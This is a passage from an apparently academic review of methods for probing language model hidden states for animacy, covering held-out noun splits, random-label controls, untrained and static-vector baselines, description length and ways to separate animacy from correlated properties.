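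The inflection scores show that some properties remain easy to read from hidden states at every depth, but they may not be a good guide to animacy. English usually marks inflection in the spelling, with endings like "-ed" and "-s", but it has no such endings for animacy. For words split into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the hidden state of the last token, which often contains the inflectional ending. They also point out that the lexeme task has far more possible answers than the inflection task, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

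### What a good score on held-out nouns supports

Suppose a probe for animacy labels 37 of 40 held-out nouns correctly. It can't have memorised their labels, and it is very unlikely to have done this well by luck. The probe direction must therefore be detecting something that the hidden states of the held-out animate nouns share with those of the animate training nouns. The researcher's labels didn't create this similarity, because the model was frozen and would have computed the same hidden states whatever the labels.

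Because of Cover's theorem, accuracy on the training nouns couldn't support this argument. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states for scientific abstracts on different topics were linearly separable. They avoided the same problem by dropping two topics that had fewer abstracts than some of their models had dimensions.

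A probe's single direction may combine several features, none of them shared by all animate nouns. For example, the animate training nouns might be ten birds, ten medical occupations and ten family relationships. If the hidden states of each group share a direction of their own, the probe can add the three directions into one. It will then classify "sparrow" correctly because it resembles "robin", and "surgeon" because it resembles "doctor", even if the hidden states of "sparrow" and "surgeon" have nothing in common.

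Unlike an ordinary lexical split, a category split can distinguish this patchwork from a general feature, so Li's human nouns are interesting despite the problem with the objects. Even if a probe succeeds on a category split, the common feature might only correlate with animacy.

### Held-out nouns are not new to the language model

A held-out noun is missing from the probe's training data but not from the language model's. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which must have included "surgeon" many times, along with verbs like "said" and "decided". Classifying "surgeon" correctly therefore shows where training has placed a familiar word in the model's representation space, but not that the model could infer whether an unfamiliar word names something animate. Testing that requires invented nouns that are missing from the model's training data too.

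Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested the same models on nouns they had been trained on and on new ones. The property in this study was shape. Young children learn that a ball is round, and they also learn that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Psychologists call this kind of generalisation an overhypothesis. It lets a child who has seen one example of an unfamiliar object guess the shape of other objects with that name.

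Cacioli tested whether language models learn this too by training small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. In the main text, each of 32 nouns always had the same shape, while its colour and texture varied. Seven other texts changed this pattern. Cacioli trained three sizes of model on five random versions of each text, for a total of 120 training runs.

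When given a noun from training and a choice of two shapes, the models always gave the correct shape the higher probability. A linear probe at the sixth layer of the largest models picked the noun's shape out of ten with 99.2 per cent accuracy. For eight nouns absent from training, the models gave the correct shape the higher probability between 51 and 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

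There are problems with both parts of the conclusion these figures seem to support, that a property can be almost perfectly decodable and yet of no use for new words.

The probe's 99.2 per cent accuracy was not measured on held-out nouns. Cacioli trained and tested it on 80 examples involving the 32 trained nouns, so many nouns were probably in both the training and test sets. In another version of the text, the feature that stayed constant was chosen at random for each noun, and a probe for shape still scored about 87 per cent. Much of the 99.2 per cent may therefore come from recognising which noun is present. Cacioli reports that accuracy fell to 11.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled, but this is evidence against that explanation only if all examples of a noun were given the same shuffled label. If one noun had several different labels, even a lookup table of nouns would have failed.

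The test on new nouns was also impossible to pass, because nothing in the training text or the question indicated which shape went with a new noun. A child who fully understood that names go with shapes would have had to guess, and would also have scored about 50 per cent.

In a smaller, more informative follow-up experiment, Cacioli put a sentence giving the new noun's shape before the question. The correct shape's average rank in the models' predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The sentence had made the models more likely to repeat the shape they had just processed, without connecting it with the noun.

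Cacioli also found that these models had so much trouble telling the new nouns apart because training had never adjusted the fixed vectors they looked up for those nouns. At the sixth layer, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, was 0.728 between trained nouns and about 0.999 between new ones. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' fixed vectors with those of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735. With the original vectors, any linear probe would have given nearly all the new nouns the same label, however well it sorted the trained ones.

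This wouldn't happen in quite the same way in a large model such as Llama. Its tokenizer would split an unfamiliar word like "blicket" into shorter pieces that are common in its training data, so different invented nouns would have different hidden states. But these pieces also occur in real words, which can affect the probe's result. A probe might label "florbist" as animate because "dentist" and "pianist" have the same ending. That label would be reasonable given how English words are formed, but a researcher who wanted to test anything else would need invented nouns without such endings.

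The researcher also has to give the model some information about the noun. Elman did this in 1990 with the invented word "zog". After training the network, Elman replaced "man" with "zog" throughout the sentences and ran the network on them without further training. The average hidden state for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as the one for "man" had. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the words before "zog" must have determined this position.

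A similar test for a current model could use a short passage in which a blicket wakes up hungry and goes looking for food. The researcher would then apply a probe trained on ordinary nouns to the hidden state at an occurrence of "blicket" that comes after all the clues.

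## Baselines and controls for a probe's score

The hypothetical animacy probe labelled 37 of 40 held-out nouns correctly, or 92.5 per cent. Belinkov points out that such a score can't be called high or low without a comparison. The lowest baseline is to always give the most common label, which scores 50 per cent when half the nouns are animate. For an upper limit, Belinkov suggests human performance, the best published result, or a model trained for the task. Human agreement about animacy depends heavily on the nouns. Native speakers confirmed only 78 per cent of Gregorio and colleagues' labels for English non-human animates, so a probe that matched 92.5 per cent of those labels would probably have learned some quirks of the labelling.

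More informative comparisons keep the type of probe and change either the labels or the vectors.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 model built from recurrent networks, using about 40,000 sentences and 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word type and gave it to every occurrence of the word, so every "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. These tags were unrelated to anything ELMo had learned, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

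They compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries because they have a hidden layer between input and output.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the larger network learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence of how ELMo arranges parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised a lot. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably limit memorisation, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

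Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this could explain its small lead in accuracy.

These figures come from test sentences in which most words had also occurred in training. Under a lexical split, where memorised labels don't help, any probe for animacy would average 50 per cent on random labels, and the hypothetical probe's selectivity would be 92.5 − 50 = 42.5. This is the same as its lead over guessing, so the control adds no information to the result from the split.

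Random labels can reveal leaks between the training and test sets. Suppose the researcher randomly draws one label for each family of nouns, so that "nurse" and "nurses" share it. If the control score, averaged over many draws, is clearly above 50 per cent, some families probably have nouns in both sets. A single draw isn't enough, because with 40 test nouns the score typically varies by about 8 points by chance.

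Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks for two reasons. First, a control task gives every word a single label, unlike real language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. This matters less for animacy, since most nouns have one usual label. Second, they question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, when learning a language involves memorising so many words. This is a fair objection to choosing probes by their selectivity, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing on new nouns.

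A third objection is that the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 small and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. Logistic regression scored 48.8 per cent on the trained model and 35.8 per cent on the random one, and a small neural network scored 69.6 and 45.7 per cent. If the score measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should have been about the same on both models. Trained hidden states evidently make words easier to recognise, or at least easier to attach labels to.

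This led to a contradiction when they tested their own method, which learns vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag. Its selectivity was only 19.8, the lowest of the three methods. Yet its accuracy on real tags fell from 94.3 per cent with the trained model to 13.1 per cent with the random one, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always choosing the most common tag. By that comparison, it learned the least on its own. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank methods that interact with the model differently.

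### Untrained networks

A copy of the model with random weights provides a baseline for real labels too. In the same experiments, logistic regression predicted real parts of speech with 89.6 per cent accuracy from trained GPT-2 and 38.8 per cent from the random copy. The random copy had learned nothing about English, but its accuracy was still about three times the majority baseline. It gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with which tags.

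Hewitt and Liang used a milder version of this baseline, passing ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on the network's output and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training that layer had hardly helped. But selectivity was much lower on the untrained network, at 20.6 against 31.4, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words there.

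In an experiment on animacy, a researcher can reset all of the model's weights to random values, or keep the trained input vectors and reset only the layers above them. If every weight is reset, the vectors for "surgeon" and "doctor" have no particular resemblance, so a probe should get about half of the held-out nouns right. A clearly higher score would suggest that the training and test nouns share tokens. If the researcher keeps the trained input vectors, the probe may do well because "surgeon" and "doctor" may already have similar vectors before the first layer. The difference between that score and the score on the fully trained model measures what the trained layers add.

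### Static word vectors

Another baseline replaces the hidden states with static word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information static vectors and BERT's hidden states each contain about parts of speech in eleven languages. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and by less than 9 per cent of the total uncertainty about the part of speech. They concluded that the word alone usually determines its part of speech. The word alone determines animacy at least as often, so static vectors are a demanding baseline for an animacy probe.

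In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied this baseline to four published claims that language models' hidden states represent places, dates, pain and emotions. The best known of these came from Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2024 trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. They took the results as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

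Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static vectors for the same names, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. A second baseline used vectors trained on Wikipedia for specific places and people, so two people with the same name have different vectors. The scores below are for held-out names. R² is the share of the variation the predictions explain, with 1 being perfect.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
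|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static vector for the place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B hidden state | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B hidden state | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half of the variation. Vectors for particular places and people match Llama-2 on year of death and Pythia on coordinates, but the match with Pythia holds only for R². Pythia's median error in kilometres is less than half that of the place vectors, so whether two methods tie can depend on the measure.

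To explain the language models' advantage, Barenholtz then tested a rule that predicts every place to be at its country's average position. This rule reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 and 0.23), though better than GloVe's (0.06 and 0.05). Most of Llama-2's lead therefore came from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations could also achieve.

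Another test took Llama-2's hidden states and removed whatever a linear rule could predict from the static vectors. The probe's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference. Much of what the probe had found in Llama-2 was therefore also available in the static vectors.

When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than predicting the average position of the held-out places. This is only weak evidence that animacy probes would fail on held-out categories, because an animacy probe trained without birds still has examples of both labels, whereas a probe trained without Africa has to predict coordinates for a region it has no examples from.

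The pain test used short sentences, such as one about a knife slicing into a finger, and matched control sentences about fear, sadness or nothing unpleasant. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. Static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the original study reported that every language model separated the two. In the emotion test, static vectors picked the right one of twelve emotions for 41 to 51 per cent of stories that never named it, compared with 11 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion. The original stories were not public, so the emotion test used similar ones, and its results can't be compared directly with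 those of the language model in the original study.

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on held-out items, cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, but doesn't conclude that language models lack such a model. The strongest baseline also calls for caution, because it is given the person or place each name refers to, which Llama-2 has to work out, and because it was trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test items. The largest language model that Barenholtz probed has 7 billion parameters.

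Suppose a logistic regression on static vectors also labels 37 of the 40 held-out nouns correctly. This would undermine the claim that the language model had to go beyond word associations to separate animate from inanimate nouns. One linear rule would still carry over to new nouns in the model's hidden states, as it would in the static vectors. The result also wouldn't show that either set of vectors lacks information about animacy, since a model trained only on text has to learn about animacy from word associations in some form.

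A tie would also be unsurprising, because the neutral frame gives the language model no useful context. A tie on ordinary nouns doesn't show how the probes would compare when context matters. A static vector for "peanut" is the same in a sentence about a salted peanut as in one about a peanut in love, so a probe that uses only this vector has to give both the same label. It cannot score above 50 per cent on pairs of sentences that share a noun but need different labels.

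If Llama's hidden states score higher than these static vectors, this may be because they have more dimensions (4,096 versus 300) or because Llama was trained on far more text, rather than because they represent animacy better. Barenholtz checked the effect of dimension count by reducing the language models' hidden states to 300 dimensions, which lowered R² by only a few hundredths. An animacy study could run the same check.

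### Spelling and other text-only baselines

Several English endings, such as "-er", "-or" and "-ist", are common on nouns for people, and a lexical split doesn't remove this clue. Suppose 9 of the 20 animate test nouns have one of these endings, as does one of the 20 inanimate nouns, "hammer". A rule that calls nouns with these endings animate and all others inanimate gets 9 + 19 = 28 of the 40 nouns right, or 70 per cent. A probe that scores 92.5 per cent is 42.5 points above chance but only 22.5 points above this rule.

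The researcher would train a classifier on short sequences of letters from the same 160 nouns and test it on the same 40. Scoring the probe separately on the 30 test nouns without these endings also helps. If the probe does equally well on those nouns, spelling doesn't account for most of its success.

The most revealing test nouns are those whose spelling suggests the wrong animacy, since the two usually agree. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on requests to AI assistants. Its linear probes were trained to predict three things about each request: whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires any processing, and whether it asks for a change such as a booking. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent, depending on which of four language models they used. A bag-of-words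 classifier, which uses counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words, scored 83.3 per cent. Adding short letter sequences raised this to 86.0 per cent, and a classifier using sentence vectors from a separate model scored 84.1 per cent.

The researchers also made 220 requests with misleading wording. One describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three labels right for 60.5 per cent of these requests, while the bag-of-words classifier fell to 38.6 per cent and the other two to 35.9 and 37.3 per cent.

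The probes' lead over the best of these baselines grew from 8 points to 22, which is good evidence that they use more than individual words. But the probes' score also fell by a third, so some of their success on ordinary requests may have come from the same clues that misled the simpler classifiers. The misleading requests may also be harder for other reasons, since one language model wrote them and another screened them.

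For animacy, a similar test list could include the inanimate nouns "toaster", "mirror" and "wrist" and the animate nouns "nurse", "judge" and "aunt". A classifier that relied on endings would do worse than chance on this list.

### Information and ease of extraction

So far, a higher score than a baseline has seemed to mean that the hidden states contain more information about animacy. Taken literally, this is often impossible. Pimentel and colleagues define the information that hidden states R carry about labels T as

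I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, which is one bit if half the nouns are animate. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the hidden state and makes the best possible use of it. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that for any text S and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

A language model computes its hidden states from the text, so one could infer anything from the text that one could infer from the hidden states, because one could run the model on it. This processing can't add information about the label, though it can lose some.

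Pimentel and colleagues add that BERT almost certainly loses none of the information in a sentence, because two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vectors. In principle, one could recover the sentence from its hidden states. The same should hold for an untrained network. If each noun on the list has one correct label, the word "surgeon", its hidden state in Llama and its hidden state in a copy with randomly reset weights all carry the full bit of information about that label. A perfect probe would score 100 per cent on all three, and its success would reflect facts about English nouns rather than about the model.

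A probe trained on 160 nouns is far from perfect, so its score on new nouns depends on how the model has arranged them. The score measures how easily a given kind of classifier can extract the label with a given amount of training.

Pimentel and colleagues found that static vectors gave slightly better estimates for parts of speech than BERT did in six of the eleven languages they tested. BERT's hidden states can't hold less information than the static vectors, because each word can be worked out from its hidden state. They attributed the result to limited training data, which made the information harder to extract from BERT.

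### Linear or non-linear probes

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Any real probe gives a lower bound on the information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a lower loss, so the bound is closer to the truth. They see no difference between a probe that has "learned the task" and one that has found the information in the hidden states.

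The usual argument for simple probes starts from the same theory. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Its success then shows little about what the model has done. A simple probe's success at least shows that the information is in a form other parts of the model could easily use.

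Simple probes can miss information, however. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. Their simplest probe got 89.0 per cent right and a network with two hidden layers got 93.9 per cent, so extracting some of the information seems to take a more complex rule. Their more flexible part-of-speech probe often labelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural name, perhaps because it combined the final "s" with signs that the word was a name. Hewitt and Liang took this as a warning about flexible probes, but Pimentel and colleagues replied that the flexible probe made fewer errors overall.

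The argument for complex probes is sound if the aim is to estimate information. But by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, the hidden states contain the same amount of this information as the text, so estimating it can't show what the model has done with the text. They accept this and recommend that future work focus on defining ease of extraction, which they say is more complicated than counting a probe's layers.

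Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such definition. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With K equally likely labels, n of them cost n log₂ K bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a high probability, the cost is only

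−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a hidden state and yᵢ its label. This is the same loss that trains a logistic regression, measured in bits and without the penalty. But Bob doesn't have the probe to begin with, so the full cost must include conveying it. The total is the description length.

There are two ways to calculate the description length. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. The online code doesn't send the weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both sender and receiver train the same probe on it. The sender then uses that probe to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this for each remaining block.

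With the 160 animacy labels, for example, the first 10 would cost 10 bits. If the next 10 cost 0.7 bits each, the next 20 cost 0.5, the next 40 cost 0.35 and the last 80 cost 0.25, the total is

10 + 7 + 10 + 14 + 20 = 61 bits,

compared with 160 without a probe. Every block after the first is also a test on held-out nouns, so random labels would save nothing on average. This works only if all the sentences for a noun are in the same block.

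Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Code lengths are in thousands of bits and come from the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
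| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. At layer 1 the accuracies differed by under 6 points, while the random tags took more than five times as many bits. The variational code gave the same pattern. Voita and Titov also found that description length was much more stable than accuracy across ten versions of the probe, which reduces the need to search for a selective probe.

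Description length doesn't settle every comparison, because other measures can disagree with it. For parts of speech, layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on description length but worse on selectivity. Description length still depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the model, as Belinkov notes. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and three co-authors proposed reporting accuracy and complexity separately. On their view, a probe is worth keeping if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and researchers can compare two sets of hidden states by the best trade-offs between accuracy and complexity that each allows.

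The linear probe suits the hypothetical animacy experiment because the claim is that a single linear rule carries over to new nouns. If a non-linear probe got 39 of the 40 test nouns right instead of 37, the two-noun difference would be too small to justify switching. A clear lead for the non-linear probe on several hundred held-out nouns would be more interesting, since it might mean, for example, that people and animals lie on opposite sides of the inanimate nouns, so that no single hyperplane can separate animate from inanimate.

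## Separating animacy from properties that go with it

A probe can beat all of these baselines on held-out nouns and still be detecting something other than animacy. Suppose 16 of the 20 animate test nouns in the hypothetical experiment name people and 4 name mammals, while the 20 inanimate ones all name tools. A rule that calls a noun animate only if it names a human gets 36 of the 40 right, one fewer than the probe. Rules that check whether the noun names something that is alive, acts on purpose, or has a head and limbs each get all 40. A lexical split doesn't separate these properties from animacy, because the training nouns also name people, mammals and tools, and the same rules fit them just as well.

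This mix is realistic. The English texts that Gregorio and colleagues annotated contain 3,085 occurrences of nouns for humans, 849 of nouns for other animate things and 22,375 of inanimate nouns. On these texts, a rule that labels only the human nouns as animate would match 97 per cent of the animacy labels.

Belinkov notes that a dataset is an imperfect proxy for a task. Here, 240 labelled nouns stand in for the task of telling animate from inanimate things. Belinkov adds that, at the time of the review, researchers had hardly studied how the size and composition of a probing dataset affect the results.

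### Rival rules and edge cases

The table compares five rules a probe might have learned. "Surgeon" gets the same label under all five, as does "spanner", and only the rule for humans labels "horse" differently. The other nouns are edge cases.

| Noun | Human | Alive | Acts on purpose | Has a head and limbs | Alive and sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
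| spanner | no | no | no | no | no |
| horse | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| oak | no | yes | no | no | no |
| bacterium | no | yes | no | no | no |
| robot | no | no | disputed | often | no |
| doll | no | no | no | yes | no |
| corpse | disputed | no | no | yes | no |
| ghost | disputed | no | yes | disputed | no |
| company | no | no | yes | no | no |

If the probe labels "oak" and "bacterium" animate but not "doll" or "company", it has probably learned something like "alive". If it labels "doll" and "corpse" animate but not "oak" or "company", a rule about bodies fits better. Labeling "ghost" and "company" animate but not "oak" or "doll" suggests a rule about acting on purpose. A probe that labels none of the seven edge cases animate could match Hanna and colleagues' definition of animacy, which is alive and sentient, or it could be detecting humans. Testing it on animals such as "horse"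 and "spider" would distinguish these two possibilities.

"Robot" is the least useful of the seven because people don't agree about it. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants rated pictures on five properties, and they agreed least about which things have agency. A robot was one of the pictures they disagreed about.

Seven nouns are also too few. "Company" can mean guests, and "doll" can be slang for a person, so a probe might label either word "animate" for reasons unrelated to businesses or toys. A researcher would need perhaps ten nouns from each of four groups (plants, toys and statues, organisations, and supernatural beings) and would compare the groups' average scores.

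The probe may not follow any single column, because its direction can combine several properties. One way to estimate the mixture is to have people rate each noun on every property, then fit the probe's scores to the ratings:

score = a + b₁ × alive + b₂ × purpose + b₃ × body + error.

The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how much each property contributes when the others stay the same. This works badly if the properties nearly always occur together. With two properties whose ratings have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

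1 / (1 − r²).

At r = 0.95 the factor is about 10, so the experiment would need about ten times as many nouns for the same precision. At r = 0.36 the factor is 1.15.

The picture study shows how to choose items so that their properties have low correlations with each other. There are 32 possible combinations of its five properties (being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, having mobility and being unpredictable), and volunteers thought of things that fit 29 of them. Other volunteers rated 300 pictures of these things. A search algorithm then picked 128 of the pictures to minimize the highest correlation between any two properties. That correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.64 when the researchers picked pictures at random. The same procedure would work for nouns.

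Even well-chosen edge cases show only how one trained probe behaves. If every training noun is a person, a mammal or a tool, a probe trained on another 160 nouns of the same kinds could classify "ghost" differently. The researcher should therefore retrain the probe on several random selections of nouns and report only the patterns that recur.

### Why "kitten" is easy after "cat"

Many held-out nouns have a close relative among the training nouns. Suppose the hidden state of "cat" lies on the animate side of the probe's boundary, at a distance m from it. If the hidden state of "kitten" is less than m away from that of "cat", it must be on the animate side too. This is a kind of interpolation, and it would work equally well with two meaningless labels.

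The same reasoning applies to whole categories. Suppose the 240 nouns come from twelve categories of 20 nouns each, six animate (such as birds and relatives) and six inanimate (such as vehicles and furniture). By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can divide the twelve category averages in any way if the averages are in general position. The division by animacy is only one of the 462 ways to split twelve categories into two groups of six. If the nouns in each category lie close together, a probe could learn any of these divisions and then classify held-out nouns well.

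A researcher can check this by extending Hewitt and Liang's control task from words to categories. The researcher gives one label to six randomly chosen categories, such as birds, vehicles and four others, and the other label to the remaining six. If probes for such arbitrary groupings also label about 90 per cent of held-out nouns correctly, the animacy probe's 92.5 per cent accuracy shows little more than that the model's hidden states group nouns by category.

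### Holding out whole categories

A category split prevents this interpolation. The researcher holds out one animate and one inanimate category, such as birds and furniture, trains the probe on the other ten, and repeats this with other pairs. Each test needs both kinds of category, because if birds were the only test nouns, a probe that labelled everything animate would get a perfect score. A probe for an arbitrary grouping should average about 50 per cent, since the training categories give no information about the labels of the held-out ones.

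Work on a related problem gives evidence of how far this can lower scores. In *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, Vu and Shwartz (2018) trained classifiers on static word vectors to recognise how two words are related, for example that a pigeon is a kind of animal. They used a random split, a lexical split and an out-of-domain split, which tests a classifier on a topic missing from its training data. They argue that a lexical split stops classifiers from memorising words but still lets them memorise regions of the vector space.

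These are their best F1 scores (out of 100) for linear classifiers, without the extra features they later proposed. BLESS and K&H+N are two collections of word pairs.

| Collection | Input | Random | Lexical | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | both words | 83.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| BLESS | second word only | 84.4 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| K&H+N | both words | 95.4 | 74.0 | 38.6 |
| K&H+N | second word only | 89.1 | 78.3 | 38.5 |

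On BLESS, keeping the training and test words separate lowers the score by 13 points, and testing on a new topic instead lowers it by less than one point more. On K&H+N, the score falls 35 points from the lexical to the out-of-domain split. Vu and Shwartz attribute this to the dataset's uneven mix of topics and relations, and found that many of their classifiers gave every pair the same label. K&H+N also has only three topics, compared with 17 in BLESS. With one topic reserved for testing and another for validation, only one was left for training, so the drop may reflect the narrow training data more than the word vectors.

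The results for the second word alone are more worrying, because a classifier can't work out how two words are related from only one of them, yet these classifiers did about as well as those given both. Vu and Shwartz's examples suggest why. When the second word was a verb, the classifier tended to label the pair as a thing and an event involving it, even for unrelated pairs such as "cloak" and "hurl". Verbs are a clue to this relation in every topic, so holding out a topic doesn't remove the clue.

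Category splits for animacy have the same limitation. Testing on birds and furniture can expose a probe that detects only humans, or one that has learned a set of separate categories. But the other rules in the table would still succeed, because birds are alive, act on purpose and have heads, and furniture has none of these properties. A rule for "not made by people" would also succeed, and the researcher would need to test the probe on natural inanimate things, such as rivers and stones, to rule it out.

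A probe may score lower on a category split partly because removing two categories leaves it with fewer training nouns, so the researcher should compare it with a probe that has lost the same number of nouns at random. The score is also more uncertain. If a probe tends to get nearly all birds right or nearly all wrong, 20 birds provide little more information than one independent test case, and twelve categories provide not many more than twelve such cases.

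### Matching the two groups of nouns

Animate nouns tend to share properties other than animacy. Nearly all of them are concrete, meaning that they name things one can see or touch, whereas inanimate nouns include abstract ones such as "justice" and "delay". If all 20 animate test nouns are concrete and 8 of the 20 inanimate ones are abstract, a rule that labels concrete nouns animate and abstract nouns inanimate gets 28 of the 40 right, or 70 per cent.

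The usual remedy is to match each animate noun with an inanimate one that has about the same frequency, concreteness rating, number of letters and number of tokens. As a check, a classifier given only these four numbers should score about 50 per cent on held-out nouns. Matching makes the list shorter and less typical of English, but it removes several other explanations for a probe's success.

Matching works only for properties that vary within both groups. Both animate and inanimate nouns can be common or rare, so a researcher can pair them by frequency. But no inanimate noun names a living person, so matching can't separate "animate" from "human", and the researcher has to compare humans with other animate things instead. Some inanimate nouns, such as "scarecrow" and "statue", name things with heads and limbs, but there are so few that a researcher has to look for them deliberately.

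### Classifiers that learned the wrong property

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) ran into this problem in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, when they trained logistic regressions on static word vectors to predict properties such as "has wheels". They started from property norms and filled in missing negative examples by inferring them from other properties, for example that food, animals and plants don't have wheels. A classifier could then succeed by telling vehicles from food, animals and plants, without detecting wheels.

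They therefore asked crowd workers about words close in meaning to the positive examples, such as the neighbours of "sledge" and "ship". They also compared each classifier with a cruder method, which averages the vectors of all words known to have a property and accepts the words nearest that average. If the classifier did well and the cruder method did badly, they took this as a sign that the vectors capture the property itself, beyond general similarity.

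The classifiers for "made of wood" and "is black" probably passed this test by separating categories such as animals and food, without detecting either property. For "made of wood", logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.84 and the crude method 0.14. For "is black", the scores were 0.75 and 0.35. Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that word vectors would not capture either property. They doubted the high scores because many of their negative examples for wood were animals and food, and many of their positive examples for black were animals.

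The results for "is dangerous" were more convincing. Logistic regression scored 0.88 on the full set and 0.86 on a smaller set that had a better mix of categories and was labelled only by crowd workers. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.76 on the smaller set, though, because 131 of its 215 words were dangerous. The classifiers also accepted "rhinoceros" and rejected "giraffe" and "zebra", which a rule for animals or for weapons couldn't do. Testing an animacy probe requires similarly close comparisons, such as "farmer" and "scarecrow", or "jellyfish" and "jelly".

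In hidden states from real sentences, the properties that go with animacy also include grammatical ones. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. The classifiers had to tell the subject of a verb from its object, such as "lawyer" from "dog" in "The lawyer chased the dog". They called such subjects agents. For each of 24 languages, they used 1,012 agents and 1,012 objects. The classifiers had a hidden layer of 64 units, so they were not linear. In the best layers, accuracy was above 90 per cent for most languages.

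Papadimitriou and colleagues then applied the classifiers to languages whose annotated texts also mark animacy. Among nouns with the same grammatical role, being animate raised the probability of the label "agent" by 16 per cent at layer 10. The classifiers gave no consistent label to subjects of passive verbs, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". The researchers conclude that multilingual BERT's representation of subjects depends on meaning as well as sentence structure.

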